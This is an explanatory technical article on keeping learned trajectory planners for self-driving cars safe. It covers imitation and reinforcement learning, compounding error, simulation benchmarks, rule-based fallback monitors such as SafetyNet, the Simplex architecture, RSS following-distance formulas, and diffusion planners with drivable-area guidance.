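# Safety verification and continual retraining of learned trajectory planners for autonomous vehicles

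## Learned trajectory planners and the problem of keeping them safe

A trajectory planner is the software in a self-driving vehicle that computes where the vehicle should be, and how fast it should move, over the next few seconds. A learned planner does this with a neural network trained on recorded human driving or in simulation, whereas older planners follow a cost function that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. A learned planner tends to improve as it trains on more data, but training does not guarantee that its paths will stay on the road or avoid other cars. Developers therefore use checks, proofs and tests to keep the planner safe, and they have to determine how much of that work is still valid after they retrain the network.

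### Between perception and control

Classical driving software is a pipeline. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) feed a perception module, which detects other road users and the drivable area of the road. A localisation module places the vehicle on a map, and a prediction module estimates where other road users will go. The planner uses all of this to produce a trajectory, and a controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) credits this arrangement with making debugging easier and letting engineers replace components independently.

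*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such planner, which drove a real car through downtown San Francisco with a rule-based layer checking its output. The network receives the car's own size and its present and past positions; the positions, sizes and types of the road users that perception has found; lanes, crosswalks and stop lines from a detailed map; traffic-light states and static obstacles; and the intended route. It receives no camera images. Its output is a series of states at equal time steps, each giving the position and heading of the rear axle together with speed, acceleration, curvature and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes). Because each position is a single point, checking whether the trajectory clips a kerb first requires working out the footprint, the ground area that the whole vehicle covers, at each state.

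The vehicle usually drives only the start of a trajectory before a newer one replaces it. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, into a planner that outputs eight positions and headings over four seconds. The software makes a new decision every tenth of a second.

That planner belongs to the other main design, the end-to-end network, which starts from raw sensor data. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute the appeal of this design to two problems with splitting the pipeline into separate modules. Engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little bearing on driving, and the simplified scene passed to the planner may lack information that the sensors captured. End-to-end training adjusts the system to improve the final trajectory. An end-to-end system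 need not be one undivided network, and many keep internal maps or object representations.

Engineers can test an object-based planner on boxes and lanes without images, and a checking program can read the same boxes. If a network goes straight from camera images to a trajectory, every test needs realistic images, and a checking program must get its list of objects from somewhere else.

### Imitation and reward

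Imitation learning is the usual starting point. The training data are N pairs (oᵢ, yᵢ), where oᵢ is what the vehicle observed at some moment and yᵢ is the trajectory a human driver then followed. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the average loss (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ)), where π_θ(oᵢ) is the network's trajectory and L measures how far it lies from the human's. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for the first stage of end-to-end training. As their loss, Vitelli and colleagues used the summed position error plus penalties on jerk and curvature. At a four-second horizon, their average displacement error, the mean distance between the network's positions and the human's, fell from 2.52 metres with 5 hours of training data to 1.18 metres with 300 hours.

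Reinforcement learning trains a network without demonstrations to copy. The network drives a simulated vehicle, a reward function scores what happens (positive for progress, say, and negative for a collision), and training raises the expected sum Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out that this takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads, so simulators supply it. Networks trained in Gigaflow, a simulator built for this purpose, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or road departures. That figure comes from self-play, in which the surrounding traffic runs on the same learned behaviour, and the attempt to reproduce it in *What Emerges and What Breaks* fell short. For end-to-end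 networks, reinforcement learning usually follows imitation as a second stage, and *OPTED* (2026) notes that nobody has yet demonstrated it at the scale that better-than-human driving would require.

### How small errors compound

An imitation-trained network learns only from situations that human drivers got into, and human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane. Once the network is driving, its output determines its next input. Yang and colleagues describe a slight lane-centring error that grows until the vehicle leaves the drivable area.

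Some invented numbers make the mechanism visible. A car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. Suppose that the planner errs by 5 centimetres to the right every second. Suppose also that its trajectories get worse the farther the car is from the centre, because the training data thin out there, so that any existing offset grows by 20 per cent per second. The offset eₙ after n seconds then follows

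eₙ₊₁ = 1.2 eₙ + 0.05,

which gives 5 centimetres after one second, 11 after two, 27 after four, 50 after six and 82 after eight. By then the car is over the line. Without the 20 per cent growth, the same error would take sixteen seconds to use up the margin. And if the planner had learned to steer back, removing 20 per cent of the offset each second, the car would settle 25 centimetres off centre and stay there. The 5-centimetre error is identical in all three cases. The outcome depends on what the network does when the car is already off centre, which is the thing that human demonstrations hardly ever show.

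In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a network that departs from the expert's action with probability ε per step, measured in situations that the expert visited. If each step can cost at most 1, the network's expected extra cost over T steps of its own driving can reach T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the network has T chances to make a first mistake and may then be in unfamiliar territory for all the remaining steps, of which there are up to T. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps (ten seconds at ten decisions per second), isolated mistakes would add at most 0.1 to the expected cost, while the bound is 10. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so no proof could remove it in general.

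Counting mistakes suits a choice among a few actions better than it suits steering, where a network never matches the human angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that on some tasks, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns from demonstrations alone exceeds its error on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. They constructed these tasks as a worst case, and ordinary roads need not resemble them. They also proved that plain imitation avoids the problem when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

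Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which creates the missing examples. The trained network drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it encountered, and the next network trains on the old and new examples. The extra cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T², if the expert could recover from the network's mistakes within a few steps.

Planners can also drift in the direction of travel. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), an imitation-trained planner kept driving straight behind a slowing car and hit it. Its training data had too few examples of the moments before a stop.

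### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the planner's output with a recorded human trajectory without letting the planner drive. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated vehicle, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. In the lane example, an open-loop test would start from the centre of the lane every time and measure an error of 5 centimetres for all three planners, including the one that leaves its lane.

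*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) introduced nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of real driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator where a planner controls the car that made the recording. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple distance-keeping rule. The planner receives a score from 0 to 1 based on collisions, road departures, progress and comfort.

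*NAVSIM* (2024) falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives real sensor data once, and the software simulates its full four-second trajectory without giving the planner further input, then scores the result much as nuPlan does. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second version with artificial camera views from up to two metres either side of the human driver's path, so that the score also reflects how well the planner recovers from errors.

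The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two planners. In a comparison by Karnchanachari and colleagues, a learned planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop, while a hand-written planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance scored 0.30. In closed loop with reacting traffic, the hand-written planner scored 0.76 and UrbanDriver 0.67. The simulated traffic follows similar rules to the hand-written planner's, which may favor that planner, but it still scored higher than UrbanDriver (0.73 against 0.68) when the traffic replayed the recording.

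Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results and found no significant rank correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score across seven planners. NAVSIM's score correlated much more strongly with closed-loop score (0.90), but that result covers only eight planners and combines figures from several papers.

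Closed-loop practice during training helps for the same reason that closed-loop tests reveal more. Gao and colleagues ran their planner in 433 scenes rebuilt from real recordings. A version trained on human logs alone failed 91 of them outright. After further training in which a program with access to the map corrected the planner's steering in situations the planner had itself drifted into, the number fell to about 35. Departures from the road or route fell from 56 to 16, while at-fault front collisions stayed at 15, which makes sense, as the corrections never told the planner to slow down. (They tuned the method on these same scenes, so the totals are probably somewhat flattering.)

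In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained one network in two ways. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, it scored 32 out of 100 after plain imitation and 87 after reinforcement learning with a reward for staying close to the recorded human driver. Plain imitation is a weak baseline, however, since the best earlier imitation-trained planner, which had a more elaborate design, had scored 83.

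### Three sources of distribution shift

Compounding error is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a planner was trained or tested on and those it now meets. In compounding error, the planner's own errors cause the difference, which can arise even on a familiar street on an ordinary day. More recordings of good human driving on that street would help little, because they too would show a car in the middle of its lane.

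New places and conditions shift the distribution of situations a planner meets, however well it drives. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four nuPlan cities. Its closed-loop score with reacting traffic was 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Training on local data is the obvious remedy here, at least for places the developer knows the vehicle will visit.

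Replacing another component in the pipeline can also give the planner inputs unlike those it was trained on, which is easy to overlook because nobody has changed the planner itself. For example, a new perception network may draw slightly larger boxes or stop detecting a cyclist slightly sooner. Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find. The closest is a nuPlan experiment in which Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the positions and sizes of detected road users, and UrbanDriver's score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The drop was small, but the noise was also mild. It moved and resized objects, whereas a real perception update may also miss some that the old version detected.

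### What an assurance attaches to

A safety guarantee is a statement that, under specified assumptions, a particular harm cannot occur or has at most a given probability of occurring. Researchers seek these guarantees for learned planners by checking each trajectory against rules, proving a property mathematically, or bounding an error rate statistically.

Rule-checking does not change the network. A safety monitor, such as the rule-based layer in SafetyNet, checks while the vehicle drives whether each trajectory stays on the drivable area, whether it overlaps with another road user's predicted position, and whether the car can physically follow it. If a trajectory fails, the car drives a fallback trajectory instead. The check depends on the accuracy of the detections and predictions it uses, so it does not account for a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed.

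A proof establishes a property of the planner before the vehicle drives. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) applies this idea to a network that steers by imitating a conventional controller. It uses a form of DAgger in which a network may gather new driving data only if it has a certificate of asymptotic stability, meaning that deviations die out over time, as with the planner that steers back in the lane example. A proof covers only its stated property and holds only for its model of the vehicle, so this certificate covers steering but not whether a pedestrian is in the way.

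A statistical bound on a planner's collision rate can be computed from test runs alone. If the planner completes n independent runs without a collision, then with 95 per cent confidence its collision rate is below about 3/n per run, because at that rate or higher the chance of n runs without a collision is at most (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which is less than 5 per cent. So 3,000 runs without a collision support a rate below one in a thousand. The bound assumes that future driving resembles the test runs, an assumption that fails under distribution shift.

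Retraining puts the last two kinds of evidence in doubt. In continual retraining, developers repeatedly update a planner already in service with newly collected driving data; Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes such a cycle for the company's robotaxis. Each update produces new network weights, and a modest change in the weights can alter the driving a great deal. In Gao and colleagues' final training, the weights being trained changed by only 3.9 per cent from those of the original openpilot model. Together, this change and a new route input reduced the failed scenes from 247 of 433 to about 35, with the same speed-control layer around both versions.

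That change was an improvement, but an update can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two retrained planners in *Continual Drive*. Whether an update helps or harms, any measurement made on the old weights applies to a network the car no longer uses.

After the planner is updated, a safety monitor still applies the same rules to each trajectory it receives, but it may have to step in more often, or in situations for which nobody tested the fallback. A proof about the old weights has to be redone for the new ones. The evidence for the statistical bound also has to be collected again, so a developer who updates the planner every month needs 3,000 new clean runs every month, or a good argument for counting some of the old ones.

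## SafetyNet: a rule-based check around a learned planner

Level 5, the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, introduced SafetyNet in 2021. Vitelli and colleagues called its safety monitor the fallback layer. They argued that it is very hard to write a cost function that produces human-like driving, but fairly easy to write a few rules that detect dangerous or illegal trajectories. The network can then improve with more data while the rules stay the same. In November 2021, Niendorf and Agon reported in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that SafetyNet had become the default planner on the company's cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto.

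### One planning cycle

In each cycle, the network outputs a trajectory and the rule-based layer labels it feasible or infeasible. The physical check compares the acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering rate at every state with set limits. Level 5 measured these limits in vehicle tests and usually tightened them for comfort. The legal check rejects a trajectory that runs a stop sign or a red light, takes another road user's right of way, or leaves the drivable area.

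For the collision check, a separate prediction module estimates where the other road users will be. The layer draws their predicted positions on a grid and checks whether they overlap with the car's planned position. It also rejects trajectories that come too close to another vehicle, measured by distance, time to collision (how long until contact if nobody changes speed) or time headway (how long the car needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now).

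If the trajectory passes everything, the car drives it unchanged. If it fails any check, the layer generates a set of candidates that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The candidates go through the same checks, and the car drives the survivor closest to what the network wanted:

τ = argminᵢ ‖τ̄ − τⁱ‖₂,

where τ̄ is the network's trajectory, τⁱ is the i-th candidate that passed, and the double bars measure the distance between the two. So if the network cuts a corner, the car can follow the lane round at a similar speed and need not stop. Niendorf and Agon give a milder case, in which the network chooses to stop too close to a red light and the layer enforces a minimum distance.

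### What the simulation and the road test measured

Level 5 had recorded 380 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco and cut them into 25-second scenes. The network trained on 300 hours, and the other 80 served as a closed-loop test. In each test scene, the other road users followed their recorded paths but changed speed when necessary to avoid a collision.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
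|---|---|---|
| Collisions (within 5 cm of a road edge, obstacle or road user) | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness (well behind the human driver and much slower) | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer cut collisions by 95 per cent, which is far too much to be chance. The paper gives only rates, but if the car averaged 15 miles an hour, it would have covered 1,200 miles in 80 hours, and collisions would have fallen from about 110 to five or six. The remaining rate is much less certain because it is based on so few events. It is also high, at one collision every 217 miles, though some of these were near misses of under 5 centimetres. The layer made the car hold back more often, increasing passiveness by 29.5 per cent.

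The monitor cannot account for pedestrians that the perception system fails to detect. This test could not reveal that weakness, because the scenes stored only what the perception system had detected and the simulator treated those detections as the truth.

The engineers reviewed the network's mistakes by hand and found that it cut corners too closely and treated buses as if they were about the size of cars. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming vehicles near traffic lights. They traced this failure to the artificial disturbances they had added to the training data to teach the network to recover from its own errors. The rule-based layer caught the mistake in these examples.

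The road test covered a little over 150 miles of San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. The test showed that the checks could run on a real car with real perception, and that the network could merge, yield to pedestrians and edge around parked cars without help. It provided very little evidence about collisions, because at the simulated rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles, a 150-mile drive would have about an even chance of having none, and the safety drivers were there to prevent any. The test also did not include a comparison with the layer switched off.

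Vitelli and colleagues also describe a failure of the rule-based layer in simulation. The last network trajectory the layer accepted had brought the car close to the line between it and oncoming traffic, which no rule forbade. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the layer's fallback trajectory could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers had studied this problem for decades as the Simplex architecture. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a switch that selects between them. In SafetyNet, these three parts are the network, the lane-following candidates and the checks. Commercial designs use similar pairings. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software, which the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses, as an end-to-end driving system with a parallel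 classical safety stack, and Waymo's robotaxis have an onboard validation layer.

Simplex began as a way to upgrade software safely. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wrote about factories that kept outdated programs because a faulty replacement could halt production. The usual safeguard was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. But if engineers upgraded only a minority of the computers, the old version outvoted the new one, and if they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version made the system fail. Simplex lets a single new controller take charge as long as the machine stays within safe bounds. To demonstrate this, Sha and his colleagues invited audiences to put arbitrary bugs into software that was balancing an upright pendulum, and the bugs could not degrade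 the balancing.

Sha explains the principle with a larger example, the Boeing 777, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The aircraft's normal flight controller is new and complex, and its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions from which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

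That condition determines when the switch has to act. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary truck, with a trusted controller that can brake at 8 m/s², needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the switch makes a decision every tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres between decisions. If the truck is 26 metres away and the switch leaves the planner in control for another tenth of a second, the car gets through that interval without a collision but ends it 24 metres from the truck. The trusted controller can then no longer stop in time, and the car hits the truck at 4 metres per second. The switch therefore has to act by 27 metres, and every further tenth of a second that the brakes take to respond adds 2 metres to that distance.

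The trusted controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can still keep the vehicle safe. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* generalizes the truck example. At each step, the switch computes whether the untrusted controller could take the machine out of that region before the next decision. If so, the trusted controller takes over. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) state the requirement for a set of states: from every state in the set, the safety layer must have at least one safe action that leads to another state in the set. A vehicle that starts inside the set can then stay inside indefinitely.

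The region is hard to work out, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on designing a safe switch. If engineers draw the region too small, the switch interrupts good driving, and if they draw it too large, the switch acts too late. SafetyNet has no proved region and uses margins on distance, time to collision and headway as a rough substitute. The car beside the dividing line had satisfied all of these margins.

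### How much distance is enough

For a car following another in the same lane, the boundary of the recoverable region has a simple formula. It comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a safety argument that did not depend on the planner's driving record, because they calculated that supporting a rate of one fatality per billion hours by test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again. Retraining a planner raises a similar problem.

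The minimum safe distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)}.

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_r or harder until it stops. The hardest braking expected from the front car is b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

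The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough because b_r is smaller than b_f. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during the response, assured braking of 4 m/s² behind and maximum braking of 8 m/s² ahead. Then

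d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 441/8 − 400/16 ≈ 40.4 metres.

Assuming that the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s² halves the third term and reduces the distance to about 12.8 metres. The argument about stopping points still holds when the two rates are equal. With cars 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour at the cautious spacing and about 4,000 at the optimistic spacing. If a planner keeps a 40-metre gap in city traffic, other drivers will also move into it, and the car will have to drop back again.

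Optimistic assumptions also have a drawback. If the rear car keeps a gap of 12.8 metres but can brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, it hits the braking car ahead about two seconds later at a relative speed of nearly 11 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values, since choosing them amounts to deciding what drivers may reasonably expect of one another.

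When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the rear car to accelerate at no more than a during the response time, then requires it to brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later proved that such collisions do not occur, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. The proof covers only collisions that the car would cause, since no rule can prevent other drivers from hitting a car with traffic on all sides.

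### Retraining the planner behind a fixed monitor

None of these rules contains the planner's weights. Bansal and colleagues prove that their monitor always selects a safe action if its checks are correct, a safe action is always available and the vehicle is operating within the conditions for which they designed the safety layer. The proof makes no assumption about how the planner works, so it still applies after the planner is retrained. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, went further and retrained a neural controller while it was in operation, with a trusted controller ready to take over. They tried this on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas.

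Vitelli and colleagues trained networks on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of driving data. With the fallback layer switched on, simulated collisions stayed close to zero for all of them. They concluded that even an immature planner, trained on less than 50 hours of data, could safely drive on the road with the layer in place. This was the closest SafetyNet came to testing retraining, since it applied the same rules to very different networks. But the simulator counted every detection as correct.

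Frequent software updates were also part of the motivation for the Supervisor, a monitor for motion planners that dates from 2020. Updates complicate approval because the approved software keeps changing. The idea was to certify a small, stable monitor to the strictest level of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, and leave the planner uncertified. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) trace the concept to Stahl and colleagues' work on autonomous racing and run a version of it on a separate processor. Their version also checks timing and returns a negative result if no new trajectory arrives within a set limit. Checking a trajectory on this processor took between 1.09 and 1.20 milliseconds. A much faster desktop computer was usually quicker, but its times ranged from 0.11 to 1.53 milliseconds, and a dependable worst case matters more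 for a safety check than a good average. The unfinished prototype had no collision check or complete fallback, and its design takes detections and predictions from the main driving software.

That last dependence matters a great deal after an update. In Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, a modern relative of SafetyNet corrects the throttle, brake and steering commands of an end-to-end network, using five fixed rules, one of which has an RSS-style stopping distance. It raised the network's rate of completed tasks by 15 per cent and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53 per cent in simulation. The rules need no retraining. However, they read object detections and a map of the scene from the same network that they are correcting, so retraining the network can change what the rules have to work with.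 The planned path matters as well. If it swings steadily to one side, the guard assumes that the network is steering around an obstacle, narrows the strip of road in which it looks for hazards, and lets the manoeuvre go ahead. A retrained network that swerves more often would therefore get more lenient treatment from rules that nobody had touched. (The guard also uses radar to look for solid objects of any kind, which gives it some protection against missed detections.)

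A monitor can also have a blind spot from the start. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) puts hand-written conditions around a camera-only planner, but the map those conditions read does not include cyclists. If an update made the planner worse around cyclists, the map-based conditions could not compensate. The paper warns that its fixed conditions do not replace a safety case, the full argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

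Perception Simplex, the predecessor of Bansal and colleagues' design, avoids this dependence with its own obstacle detector. The detector runs a classical algorithm on lidar data and is proven to find any obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. More distant obstacles must be taller for the guarantee to hold, which limits how fast the car can safely go. Retraining the driving network does not affect the detector or its guarantee. However, the detector reports only that an obstacle is present, and the monitor can respond only with a full stop.

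Stopping can also cause a collision. If the monitor makes the car brake hard, the car is the front car in RSS terms, and the driver behind may not have left enough room. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the slow end of the human range that Moller and colleagues cite, and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 30 metres. With a gap of 20 metres, a headway of one second, the driver hits the car at a relative speed of 12 m/s. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, 9 metres is enough. Hard braking is worth that risk when there is a pedestrian ahead, but not for a false alarm, and Patiño Idarraga and colleagues note that a monitor that only looks for objects in a fixed box in front of the car will brake for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends.

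SafetyNet's simulation is weak evidence on this point, because the other road users adjusted their speed to avoid collisions. The layer reduced uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent overall with the network tested, but a different network might trigger the emergency stop more often.

This is why the intervention rate needs measuring again after each update. The fallback layer failed to prevent about 5 per cent of the collisions the network would have had alone. If an update doubled the network's collision rate without the layer, and the layer still prevented 95 per cent, the car would have 9.2 collisions per 1,000 miles instead of 4.6. The result with immature networks suggests that the layer might prevent more than 95 per cent, at least in simulation. Even so, the car would spend more time on fallback trajectories, which are cruder than the network's.

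Niendorf and Agon describe Level 5's regular automated training and evaluation of the network, both alone and with the rest of the driving software. This was partly to detect regressions, so Level 5 did not rely on the layer to make retraining safe. The 1995 Simplex design included a similar precaution. A new controller first ran alongside the old one on live data, with its output monitored but unused, and took over only once that output had settled.

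## FeaXDrive and DriveVer: moving generated trajectories back onto the road

SafetyNet either accepts the network's trajectory or replaces it with one from a rule-based generator. Replacing the whole trajectory can be unnecessary, since one that clips a kerb by 20 centimetres may be fine in every other respect. Two systems from 2026 adjust the trajectory instead. FeaXDrive (April) corrects it while a network is still generating it, and DriveVer (July), a small second network, corrects another planner's finished output.

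### From noise to a trajectory

FeaXDrive is a diffusion planner. To train one, developers take a human trajectory x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network receives x_t, t and a description c of the scene, and learns to recover x₀. To plan, the software starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean trajectory, the software uses the estimate to compute a slightly less noisy version, and the cycle repeats until no noise remains.

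Diffusion helps when there are several good trajectories to choose from. At a junction, a network trained to minimise its average distance from human trajectories may output the average of a left turn and a right turn, which goes straight ahead regardless of what is there. A diffusion planner produces one of the two turns, depending on the starting noise. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran the planner from *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* repeatedly from the same spot at an intersection without giving it a route, and it produced left turns, right turns and straight paths. It plans eight seconds ahead in ten denoising steps and can do so about 20 times a second.

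Developers can account for the edge of the road in the training loss, in the denoising steps, or in a correction afterwards. A training penalty adds no computing time while the car is driving, but Zheng and colleagues argue that such penalties often conflict with the other training objectives. They use guidance, which shifts the trajectory during denoising in the direction that lowers a cost function and needs no retraining. In one of their scenes, guidance against collisions alone sent the car off the road to escape a vehicle approaching from behind, and adding a drivable-area term to the cost function kept it on the road. However, the cost function has to be differentiable, and *ReflexDiffusion* (2026) argues that this forces engineers to use oversimplified approximations, which hurt most in safety-critical edge cases.

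### How FeaXDrive corrects a trajectory

*FeaXDrive* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the NAVSIM scenes in which two earlier diffusion planners scored zero. Leaving the drivable area was a cause of 69 per cent of DiffusionDrive's zero scores and 57 per cent of ReCogDrive's.

FeaXDrive's diffusion network, like that of Zheng and colleagues, predicts the clean trajectory x̂₀ = f_θ(x_t, t, c), whereas many others predict the noise. The software therefore has positions and headings to compare with a road at every step. Training also penalises curvature above min(0.166, 6/v²) per metre, where v is the speed in metres per second. The first limit corresponds to the test car's tightest turn, which has a radius of 6 metres, and the second to a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s². The second is the lower of the two above about 6 m/s, and at 10 m/s it corresponds to a turning radius of about 17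 metres.

For the road itself, the software takes the local part of a detailed map and computes a signed distance S(q) for each point q. This is the distance to the boundary of the drivable area, positive inside and negative outside. It then places the car's rectangular footprint at each of the H waypoints. If waypoint i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and heading θᵢ, corner j lies at

pᵢⱼ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) + R(θᵢ) δⱼ, with distance dᵢⱼ = S(pᵢⱼ),

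where δⱼ is the corner's position relative to the centre and R(θᵢ) rotates it to the car's heading. The cost is a soft barrier with a safety margin m:

L = (1/4H) Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(m − dᵢⱼ), where φ(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ).

φ is close to zero for a corner well inside the road and rises smoothly as the corner nears the edge and crosses it. Because φ never quite reaches zero, the cost would tug at perfectly good trajectories too. The software therefore activates guidance only when a corner is off the road or too close to its edge. It then replaces the estimate with

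x̃₀ = x̂₀ − η_t Φ(∇L),

where ∇L is the gradient of the cost with respect to the trajectory, Φ rescales it so that its size does not vary too much between scenes, and η_t is the step size. The next denoising step starts from x̃₀, which gives the network a chance to fit the rest of the trajectory to the correction.

Suppose that a car is finishing a right turn and still points 20 degrees towards the far kerb, with its centre 1.8 metres from it. The car is 5.18 metres long and 2.30 metres wide, like the nuPlan vehicle. Its front left corner reaches

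2.59 sin 20° + 1.15 cos 20° ≈ 0.89 + 1.08 = 1.97 metres

towards the kerb, so d = 1.80 − 1.97 = −0.17, and the corner is 17 centimetres over. The other corners are 1.6, 2.0 and 3.8 metres inside. A check on the centre point would pass this trajectory, even if it allowed for half the car's width. With an invented margin of 0.3 metres, the four corners add 0.95, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.03 to the sum, so the offending one dominates. The gradient acts on heading as well as position. Moving the centre 10 centimetres away from the kerb and reducing the angle to 17 degrees would put the corner 4 centimetres inside. That is still short of the margin, so the next step could push again.

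However, part of the car's footprint can be off the road even when all four corners are over it. On a tight right turn, for example, the inside kerb can cut into the side of the footprint between the front and rear wheels.

### What the guidance achieved

NAVSIM scores each scene as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C)/12.

DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves, which makes the whole score zero. NC does the same for at-fault collisions with other road users. EP measures progress, TTC measures time to collision, and C measures comfort. Human drivers average 94.8 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

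| Version of FeaXDrive | PDMS | Scenes leaving the road | Scenes over the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network predicts noise | 85.32 | 6.16% | 11.36% |
| Network predicts clean trajectory | 86.56 | 5.42% | 7.51% |
| + curvature penalty in training | 86.57 | 5.06% | 0.13% |
| + drivable-area guidance | 88.75 | 2.54% | 0.88% |
| + reinforcement learning on score alone | 90.56 | 1.72% | 5.79% |
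| + reinforcement learning on score and curvature (instead) | 90.00 | 1.69% | 2.40% |

Guidance halved the road departures but slightly worsened curvature. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because guidance does not change the model's weights. FeaXDrive's lead over other planners is less certain. Before reinforcement learning, the best rival in the comparison scored 88.3, and *NAVSIM* reported a standard deviation of 0.56 across three training runs of one planner differing only in random seed.

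The reinforcement learning results show that a planner can score higher while producing worse trajectories. Training on the score alone raised it by 1.8 points but increased curvature violations more than sixfold. After similar training, ReCogDrive scored 90.5, but its trajectories exceeded the curvature limit in 15.5 per cent of scenes.

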